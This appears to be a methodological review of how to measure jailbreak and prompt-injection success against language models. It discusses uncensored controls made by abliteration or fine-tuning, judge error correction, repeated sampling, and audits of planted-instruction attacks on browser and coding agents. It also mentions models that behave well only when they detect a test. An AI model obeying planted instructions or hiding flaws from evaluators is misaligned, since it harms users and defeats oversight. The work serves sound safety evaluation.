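A team that fine-tunes its own control usually makes just one, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* shows that results can vary between runs. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, versions of Llama 3.2 1B that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Part of that spread arose because a model could answer the same request differently each time. When the researchers repeated the test on a single model, the results also varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

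A nine-point difference is small next to the gap between a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses little, but it could easily change which of two defences looks better if testers measured each against a different fine-tuned control.

Fine-tuned models may also be inconsistent in what they claim to believe. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times and found that models with narrow fine-tuning often contradicted themselves, while leading commercial models rarely did. Researchers had trained the fine-tuned models to have particular faults, so uncensored models may contradict themselves less.

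Fine-tuning can also damage a control and make it look more harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes four models fine-tuned on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the Meta safety classifier used as the judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. With a judge like this, a damaged control could score high and appear to confirm that the pipeline works, whereas testers would expect the damage to produce a low score.

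### Ability and safety need separate checks

A control's ASR is a poor guide to whether the model is still capable. Hossain and colleagues compared changes in safety and ability across 48 combinations of model and alteration and call them "largely independent". The rank correlation between the change in StrongREJECT score and the change in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.39. On average, models that became more harmful also lost somewhat more ability. But the square of the correlation is 0.15, so the change in one score is a weak predictor of the change in the other.

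An uncensored control can be much less capable than its safety-tuned counterpart. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B with the settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score reduced its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, when guessing would give about 10%. The resulting model would look like an excellent positive control in a test that asks only for text, but it would probably fail as an agent.

The choice of ability test matters too. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, maths and one coding test usually fell at least as much. Scores on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge that Dombrowski and colleagues used, changed less. Their finding that uncensored models kept their WMDP accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models were undamaged, especially as one of them did much worse on trivia.

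### A procedure for qualifying a control

Testers can check a control before the main experiment in five steps.

1. **Use the same parent weights, prompt format and settings.** This rules out differences in size, original knowledge and software. Fafuła had to discard a full run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. An earlier pilot compared two models that different software had compressed, and its main finding did not hold up with uncompressed models. Testers should compare the exact text that reaches each model, and not just the prompt they wrote. If a base model needs a different format to answer at all, they should run the safety-tuned model in that format too.

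2. **Send direct harmful requests, with no attack.** This rules out substantial leftover refusals, provided that testers send enough requests. If a control refuses none of $n$ randomly chosen requests, the 95% upper limit on its true refusal rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. That is 39% for six requests but only 3% for 100. The requests should cover the same topics as the main test, because refusals may survive on one topic and disappear on others. Testers also need to make sure that the answers make sense. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) counts a response as harmful only if it is coherent as well as unsafe, and checks its main conclusions with a second judge that looks at whether the model completed the request.

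3. **Give both models harmless tasks.** This rules out a large difference in ability on those tasks. They should resemble the harmful ones and use the same tools, since a control can pass a knowledge test and still fail as an agent, like the abliterated Llama that could barely use its tools. Testers should set the largest acceptable loss in advance. Hossain and colleagues rejected altered models that lost more than 10% of their original accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

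4. **Use two controls made in different ways**, such as one abliterated model and one fine-tuned model. If both give a similar gap, a side effect of one method probably isn't responsible. With Llama 8B, for example, Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned version gave a much smaller safety gap than their abliterated one. Testers should repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds as well. Two controls can still share a fault that they inherited from their parent, such as Qwen's political slant.

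5. **Where possible, add a copy that somebody has altered to a similar degree without targeting refusal.** This shows how much of the gap could come from alteration alone. For an abliterated control, the copy could have a random edit of the same size. For a fine-tuned control, it could have the same amount of training on harmless data.

The altered copy is the hardest of these to get right. A random edit may miss the parts of the model that matter and do no damage, so testers should compare how much the copy's and the control's performance drops on harmless tasks. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a model trained on its own answers to harmless questions ended up much less harmful than one trained on answers written by people, so a model's own answers are better training data for the copy.

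Suppose the safety-tuned model has an ASR of 5%, the altered copy 15%, and the two controls 85% and 92%. The controls score 80 to 87 points higher than the safety-tuned model, and up to 10 of those points could come from alteration that did not target refusal. Testers should read the copy's extra successes before deciding how to treat them. If the answers really comply, the alteration has removed some refusals, and those points still reflect harmful answers that safety training was preventing. If the answers are garbled, the judge is scoring damaged output as harmful and has probably inflated the controls' scores too.

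## How to read a difference in attack success rates

Testers who run a safety-tuned model and an uncensored control through the same pipeline get two attack success rates. Each can be high or low, and every combination has more than one possible explanation.

| Safety-tuned model | Uncensored control | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | High | Safety training works against these attacks. The attacks were too weak to test it. The judge missed the safety-tuned model's partial answers. The software failed only for the safety-tuned model. The control has faults beyond a lack of refusals. |
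| High | High | The attacks defeat the safety training. The prompts were harmless, so both models were right to answer. The judge counts refusals as successes. Each model had so many tries that nearly every goal succeeded once. |
| Low | Low | The pipeline damages prompts, loses answers or misses compliance. Neither model can do the tasks. The control still refuses. |
| High | Low | The control is damaged, or refuses more than its makers claim. The software failed only for the control. The judge mistakes the safety-tuned model's style for compliance. Testers picked attacks that had already worked on the safety-tuned model. |

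Qualifying the control beforehand rules out most explanations that involve a faulty control. The remaining explanations involve the attacks, the prompts, the judge and the number of tries, and many of them are still possible even with a perfect control.

### Zero successes and no vulnerable model

A team that tests only a safety-tuned model and gets an attack success rate near zero cannot know whether a control would have scored high or low. One example is a 2026 audit of attacks on computer-using agents, which operate a web browser by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Several papers had reported that instructions planted in web pages could take over these agents, with headline success rates of 42% to 98%.

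*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) checked whether these kinds of attack still worked on newer models. Most of the papers had not released the exact text of their attacks, so Saban wrote ten approximations by hand from the published descriptions. Saban tried all ten on both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in two tasks, filling in a leave request and replying to an email. None of the 40 attempts succeeded.

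The agents finished their task in only 28 of the 40 runs. GPT-5.4 never completed the email reply within its step limit. An agent that gets stuck may ignore a planted instruction for the same reason it fails at its task, so 0 successful attacks in 28 runs is a fairer result than 0 in 40. With the formula $1-0.05^{1/n}$, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 7.2% for 40 runs and 10.1% for 28. Both limits assume independent runs, but Saban used each attack text in four of the 40. If runs with the same text would always have had the same outcome, the 40 runs amount to only ten independent tests, and the limit rises to 26%.

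Saban did not run a model known to be vulnerable to these attacks. Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a target of the earlier papers, but Anthropic had withdrawn it by then. The attacks also succeeded 0 times in 20 against Claude Haiku 4.5, but that model completed only one of its 20 tasks. Its result doesn't help interpret the test because attack success and task completion were both low (the low-low pattern).

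The main evidence that the software can detect a successful attack comes from an earlier phase, which tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on single-step tasks. The software recorded success rates of 6.2% and 6.9%. In nearly all of these successes, the agent stopped early because a planted message said the task was already complete. This shows that the software can detect an agent that stops too soon, but not whether it would detect one that leaks an employee's ID number halfway through a longer task. Saban did, however, read a tenth of the runs that the software had labelled as resisted.

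In another phase, Saban told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on the page, and still recorded no successful attacks. Saban takes this as evidence that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than from its prompt. The result would also have been zero if the agent had never seen the planted text. The text did reach the model in at least one run, because Claude Sonnet 4 copied the layout of a planted notice into a form, with placeholder letters where the ID number should have been.

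An ordinary uncensored model might not have been the right control here. A planted instruction works when the agent mistakes it for a request from its user, and a model can make that mistake whether or not it refuses harmful requests. A better control would be an agent that does its tasks well and is known to follow instructions it finds on web pages. If no such agent exists, a simple script that carries out every planted instruction would at least test the detection software.

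Saban also attacked the same two models as coding agents, with malicious instructions in files that the agents load before they start work. The best attack succeeded in 40 of 40 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another succeeded in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The zero success rates in the browser test therefore do not show that these models resist planted instructions in general. Saban concludes that developers have protected browser agents much better than coding agents. That may be right, but the coding test used different tasks and attacks, and a language model judged whether they succeeded, while the browser test used software that looked for planted markers such as a fake web address. Because of these differences, the coding results also do not show that the browser test works.

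Saban attributes the zero success rates mostly to the wording of the attacks, because the earlier papers with the highest rates used text that an automated attacker had optimised. A small automated search of this kind also failed in 100 runs, but it had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack. The paper does not claim that the browser agents are safe.

### Two rates that measure different things

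Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must be valid measurements of those quantities. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. This comparison cannot show which drug is better, however many patients take part.

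Testers define what an ASR should estimate by deciding what counts as harmful output, which goals they care about, and what the attacker is allowed to do. The ASR should then estimate the share of all those goals that the attacker would achieve under those conditions if someone judged every answer correctly. Two models' rates are comparable if everything but the model stays the same.

Running both models in one pipeline removes many differences in setup that can distort the comparison. Those differences can return when testers take either model's attack success rate (ASR) from another paper. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the software, which differed in the template that marks who is speaking, the model's numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The ASR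 ranged from 71% to 85%. When the researchers left out the system message, it was 47%.

A 14-point difference hardly matters if the safety-tuned model scores 12% and the control 88%, but it matters a great deal in a comparison of two safety-tuned models, or two defences, from different papers.

The choice of prompts adds more noise. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used only 40 or 50 prompts from a larger set, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers picked them. Even with 150 prompts, a model that fails on 75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58% for its attack success rate. Testers who give both models the same prompts can learn more from a small set by looking at the prompts on which only one model fails, as McNemar's test does.

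### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even when two rates should be comparable, the judge can distort them. Let $a$ be the true rate, the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of the harmful responses and a share FPR of the harmless ones. Harmful responses that the judge flags make up $\mathrm{TPR}\times a$ of the total, and harmless ones that it flags make up $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$. The expected ASR is the sum:

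$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems in their example have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other.

Those figures are enough to work out the judge's error rates. On the system that scores 0.46, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. On the system that scores 0.60, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, so a report that gave only its overall accuracy would not show that it mostly misses harm on the first and mostly raises false alarms on the second.

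Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the order reversed. The study also found that both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for compliance.

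The scoring method can greatly change an attack's ASR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, when scored by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

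The phrase search and the other two judges differed in more than strictness. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7% but recorded no successes for an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story. The language-model judge gave the fictional-story attack 37.3%. Nobody had independently checked the language-model judge in this setting, and the study ran the full experiment only once, so it is better evidence that judges disagree than of which one is right.

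If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Take an invented example in which the safety-tuned model has an observed ASR of 12% and the uncensored control 88%. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on both models, the true rates are

$$a_S=\frac{0.12-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=8.2\%,\qquad a_U=\frac{0.88-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=97.6\%.$$

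The correction widens the gap between the two rates from 76 points to 89. A judge that makes mistakes at the same rates on both models always shrinks the gap, multiplying it by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$.

The judge may make different mistakes on the safety-tuned model and the control. A safety-tuned model often discusses the harmful topic while declining to help, which could cause more false alarms. It may also comply only in part, which the judge could miss. In the table, the control's rate stays at 97.6%, and only the judge's error rates on the safety-tuned model change.

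| TPR on the safety-tuned model | FPR on the safety-tuned model | Its corrected rate | Gap in points | Control's rate divided by the safety-tuned model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 8.2% | 89 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.5% | 95 | 39 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 12.7% | 85 | 8 |

The difference between the two rates changes by at most about ten percentage points, but their ratio changes fivefold. A claim that safety training made a model "39 times safer" could depend almost entirely on a few false positives. The difference in percentage points is a much more reliable figure to report when one of the rates is close to the judge's false positive rate (FPR).

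The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the testers tested each model on 200 goals and estimated the judge's error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless human-labelled responses. The 95% interval for the safety-tuned model's 8.2% then runs from about 1% to 15%. A corrected rate below zero or above 100% can result from chance or from estimating the error rates on responses unlike the ones under test.

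With a rate this low, reading the flagged responses is often easier than correcting for the mistakes among them. An ASR of 12% on 200 goals means 24 flagged responses. About nine of them would be false alarms if the FPR were 0.05, and 19 or 20 if it were 0.10. A person could read all 24 in an afternoon and find out which estimate is closer. The testers would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged responses to look for harm the judge missed.

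People should label responses from both models, because a true positive rate estimated only on the control's open, complete answers may be too high for the safety-tuned model's partial ones.

### More tries make the gap smaller

Many studies count a goal as a success if any one of several tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

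$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose the safety-tuned model fails on 5% of tries and the control on 90%, whatever the goal.

| Tries per goal | Safety-tuned model | Uncensored control | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 85.0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 100.0% | 77.4 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100.0% | 59.9 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 100.0% | 7.7 |

Neither model has changed between the first row and the last. Testers might conclude that the safety training was nearly useless if they allowed 50 tries, but would call it very effective if they allowed only one. Each conclusion would be right for an attacker limited to that number of tries. If real attackers can ask 50 times without consequence, a model that complies on one try in 20 does little to stop them.

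Rates based on different numbers of tries are not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Huang and colleagues (2023), which reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method sampled 392 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if the best response succeeded, while the rival got a single final response. With 392 independent tries per request, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests.

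Repeating an unmodified request can work almost as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness setting raised. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for a single try without a jailbreak and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which also had about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of an attack's apparent success can come from repetition and that testers should give the unmodified requests as many tries as the attack.

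The average success rate per try isn't enough to predict what happens over many tries. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of complying with each goal on every try, and another always complies with one goal in 20 and never with the rest. Both have an ASR of 5% on a single try. After 50 tries, the first model's ASR is 92% and the second's is still 5%. In experiments on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that more randomness barely changed the single-try rate over most of the range, but gave more goals a small chance of success, which greatly raised the rate over 49 tries.

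False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of refusals and its mistakes are independent, a program that refuses everything will score 92% after 50 tries, the same as the safety-tuned model in the table. Testers should therefore run the refusing program with the same number of tries as the models.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B. When the model answered each request once, the ASR was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 tries per request, it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language-model judge. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text with a few words from the request. One of the researchers read through the responses and informally estimated an ASR of 42%. So perhaps half of the phrase search's 100% was an artefact of the judge, but a good part of the increase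 from 0% seems to be real.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, another small model, an attack that rewrites requests had an ASR of 64% with five separate searches, while the fictional-story attack had an ASR of 32% with one try. When both were limited to five responses per goal, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. Running fewer searches also changed which prompts the rewriting attack explored, so the limit on responses may not be the only cause of its drop.

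### Prompts that are not really harmful

A model can only fail a safety test on a prompt that it should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests by Chu and colleagues, which are supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One request about adult content asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy at the time and that complying with two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something rather than telling it to.

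This may explain why the models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of the requests before any attack, and with up to 94% in some categories. It also undermines Chu and colleagues' claim that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable to political misuse.

Harmless prompts distort the gap between a safety-tuned model and its control. Suppose that 30% of the prompts are harmless and both models answer all of them, and that the judge counts every answer as a success. If the true rates on the harmful prompts are 5% and 95%, the observed rates are

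$$0.7\times0.05+0.3=33.5\%,\qquad 0.7\times0.95+0.3=96.5\%.$$

Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of harmful prompts against a safety-tuned model and 95% against an uncensored one. If 30% of the test prompts are actually harmless and both models answer all of those, the observed success rates are 33.5% and 96.5%. The gap falls from 90 points to 63, and the safety-tuned model looks much less safe than it is. If it instead wrongly refuses all the harmless prompts, its observed rate is 3.5%, so the test makes it look better for refusing reasonable questions.

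The uncensored control cannot reveal harmless prompts in a test set, because it answers them as readily as harmful ones and gets the high score that testers expect. Somebody has to read the prompts and compare them with a written definition of harm, and people will disagree about some topics. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal in some countries and legal in others. They recommend using only requests that most developers would want their models to refuse.

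### Attackers weaker than their targets

An uncensored control also does not reveal whether the attacks are too weak. It complies with direct requests, so it will score high under any attack that leaves the request readable. A safety-tuned model's low score could then mean either that the model is safe or that the attacks were weak.

This matters more as testers delegate attacks to language models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target. Safety-tuned models tend to refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first fine-tuned 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. Uncensored models therefore served as attackers in this study rather than as controls. Each attacker used four kinds of attack on 50 goals from HarmBench, with up to 25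 tries per goal.

Attackers' average ASR rose roughly linearly with their capability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The highest ASR that any attacker achieved against a target declined slowly as targets became more capable, then fell rapidly once the target was about as capable as the strongest attacker.

For each target $t$, the researchers modelled the log-odds of success as a straight line:

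$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=\alpha_t+\beta_t\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's capability relative to the target's, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers fitted to that target's results. This gives an S-shaped curve. If weakening the attacker by some amount lowers the ASR from 90% to 50%, weakening it by the same amount again lowers it to 10%. The ASR changes fastest when it is near 50%, so small differences between attackers matter most there.

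More capable models may be harder to break for reasons other than capability itself. They are often newer, and their developers may also have put more work into safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected for their capability, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. They excluded these models when fitting the general trend for targets.

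The capability gap between attacker and target affects how to read a difference in attack success rate (ASR). If the control is a smaller model than the safety-tuned one, it is easier to attack because of its size as well as its lack of refusals, and the difference in ASR reflects both. If a developer uses the same attacker every year, its models' ASRs may also fall because the models have become more capable while the attacker has not. The lower ASRs would reflect real protection against attackers of that strength, but they would be little evidence of protection against stronger ones.

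Testers can check whether an attacker is strong enough by running it on an older safety-tuned model that people have already broken. A high ASR there shows that the attacker can overcome some safety training, which a high ASR on an uncensored model does not show.

### How much a failed attack should change anyone's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes a way to calculate how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides. The paper is a July preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, and Kaur calls its mathematics elementary.

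Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one. The procedure fails with probability $1-q_1$ on the unsafe model and $1-q_0$ on the safe one. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Kaur measures the evidence in bits:

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

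When $q_1$ is higher than $q_0$, each bit of evidence from a failed attack halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Bits from independent repetitions add up. The table uses Kaur's illustrative values, and its last column assumes the testers initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

| Success rate on unsafe models, $q_1$ | Success rate on safe models, $q_0$ | Evidence from one failure | Probability that the model is unsafe after one failure |
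| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits | 50% |

All three procedures break unsafe models 90% of the time, but a failure means something very different for each. If a procedure works equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence that the model is safe. A high ASR therefore doesn't make an attack a good test. Like the AUROC that Gautam and colleagues used, $\kappa$ depends on how well the procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones.

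Kaur says that testers need a positive control to estimate $q_1$, and that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report the results. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. If testers can only say that $q_0$ is below some limit, they can use that limit in place of $q_0$ to get a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

An uncensored model can stand in for an unsafe model only if the failures testers worry about are as obvious as its own. Hardly anyone suspects that a released safety-tuned model will answer every harmful request, so ruling that out is of little use. Testers can more realistically worry that a model almost always refuses but fails on a rare kind of request, or that it behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

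Suppose a procedure succeeds on 90% of attempts against the uncensored control, 10% against a safe model and 11% against a model with a rare flaw. One failed attempt then gives 3.17 bits of evidence that a model is safe rather than like the control. The same failure gives only $\log_2(0.90/0.89)$, or 0.016 bits, of evidence that the model is safe rather than rarely flawed, and it would take almost 200 independent failures to reach 3.17. If a model doesn't show its flaw when it detects a test, even 200 failures may not help distinguish it from a safe model.

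Fixed lists of prompts can also miss rare flaws. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts like these, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of the 520 will produce any. That chance rises to 59% if the true rate is 0.1%, and to 95% if it is 0.01%. A clean result is therefore good evidence only against common failures. For those failures, the calculation supports Kaur's argument against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether.

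Those percentages hold only if the prompts are independent, but many prompts in a benchmark are variations on the same template. If each template has ten variations whose results have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. The problem is worse when the attacker adapts, because each message depends on the responses to earlier ones. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign of 100 linked messages as one trial. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different attacker or random seed.

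### What a report should disclose

Readers can apply these corrections only if testers publish the necessary numbers. Kaur looked at nine documents in which developers described their models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which gives 4 harmful cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a single user would experience.

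The recommendations of Chouldechova, Kaur, Nguyen and their colleagues overlap a good deal. Applied to a safety-tuned model and its control, they suggest that a report should include:

- the exact version of each model, the method used to make the control, and the control's results on harmless tasks and on direct harmful requests
- the definition of a successful attack, including whether the answer has to be useful
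- the prompts or the rule for selecting them, and the share that people confirmed as harmful
- the attacks, the attacker model if there was one, its budget, and its results on a safety-tuned model that people had already broken
- the number of tries per goal, the rule for combining them, and the results for one try and for unmodified requests with the same number of tries
- the system prompt, the prompt template, the limit on output length and the settings for randomness
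- the judge's TPR and FPR on each model, and the number of labelled responses behind them
- the number of goals, successes, refusals, blank responses and errors for each model, and the number of goals on which only one model failed
- the number of separate templates or campaigns, so that readers do not count related prompts as independent
- the lowest failure rate that the test could reliably have detected

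Most of this takes little effort, because testers already have the information when they run the test. Labelling responses from both models takes the most work. If testers can label only a small sample, they should prioritize responses from the safety-tuned model, because a few false alarms can change its rate the most.

Deciding whether to publish the attacks is harder. In four of the six papers Saban audited, the researchers had attacked a model that is no longer available and had not released the text of their attacks, so nobody can reproduce the results. Saban wants researchers to release either the text or the attacker model, but either would also help anyone who wants to misuse a current model. Testers who release neither can still run the attacks on later models or share them privately with other evaluators.

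Testers should also store every response along with the judge's verdict, so they can rescore the responses if the judge turns out to be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for part of their paper because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.
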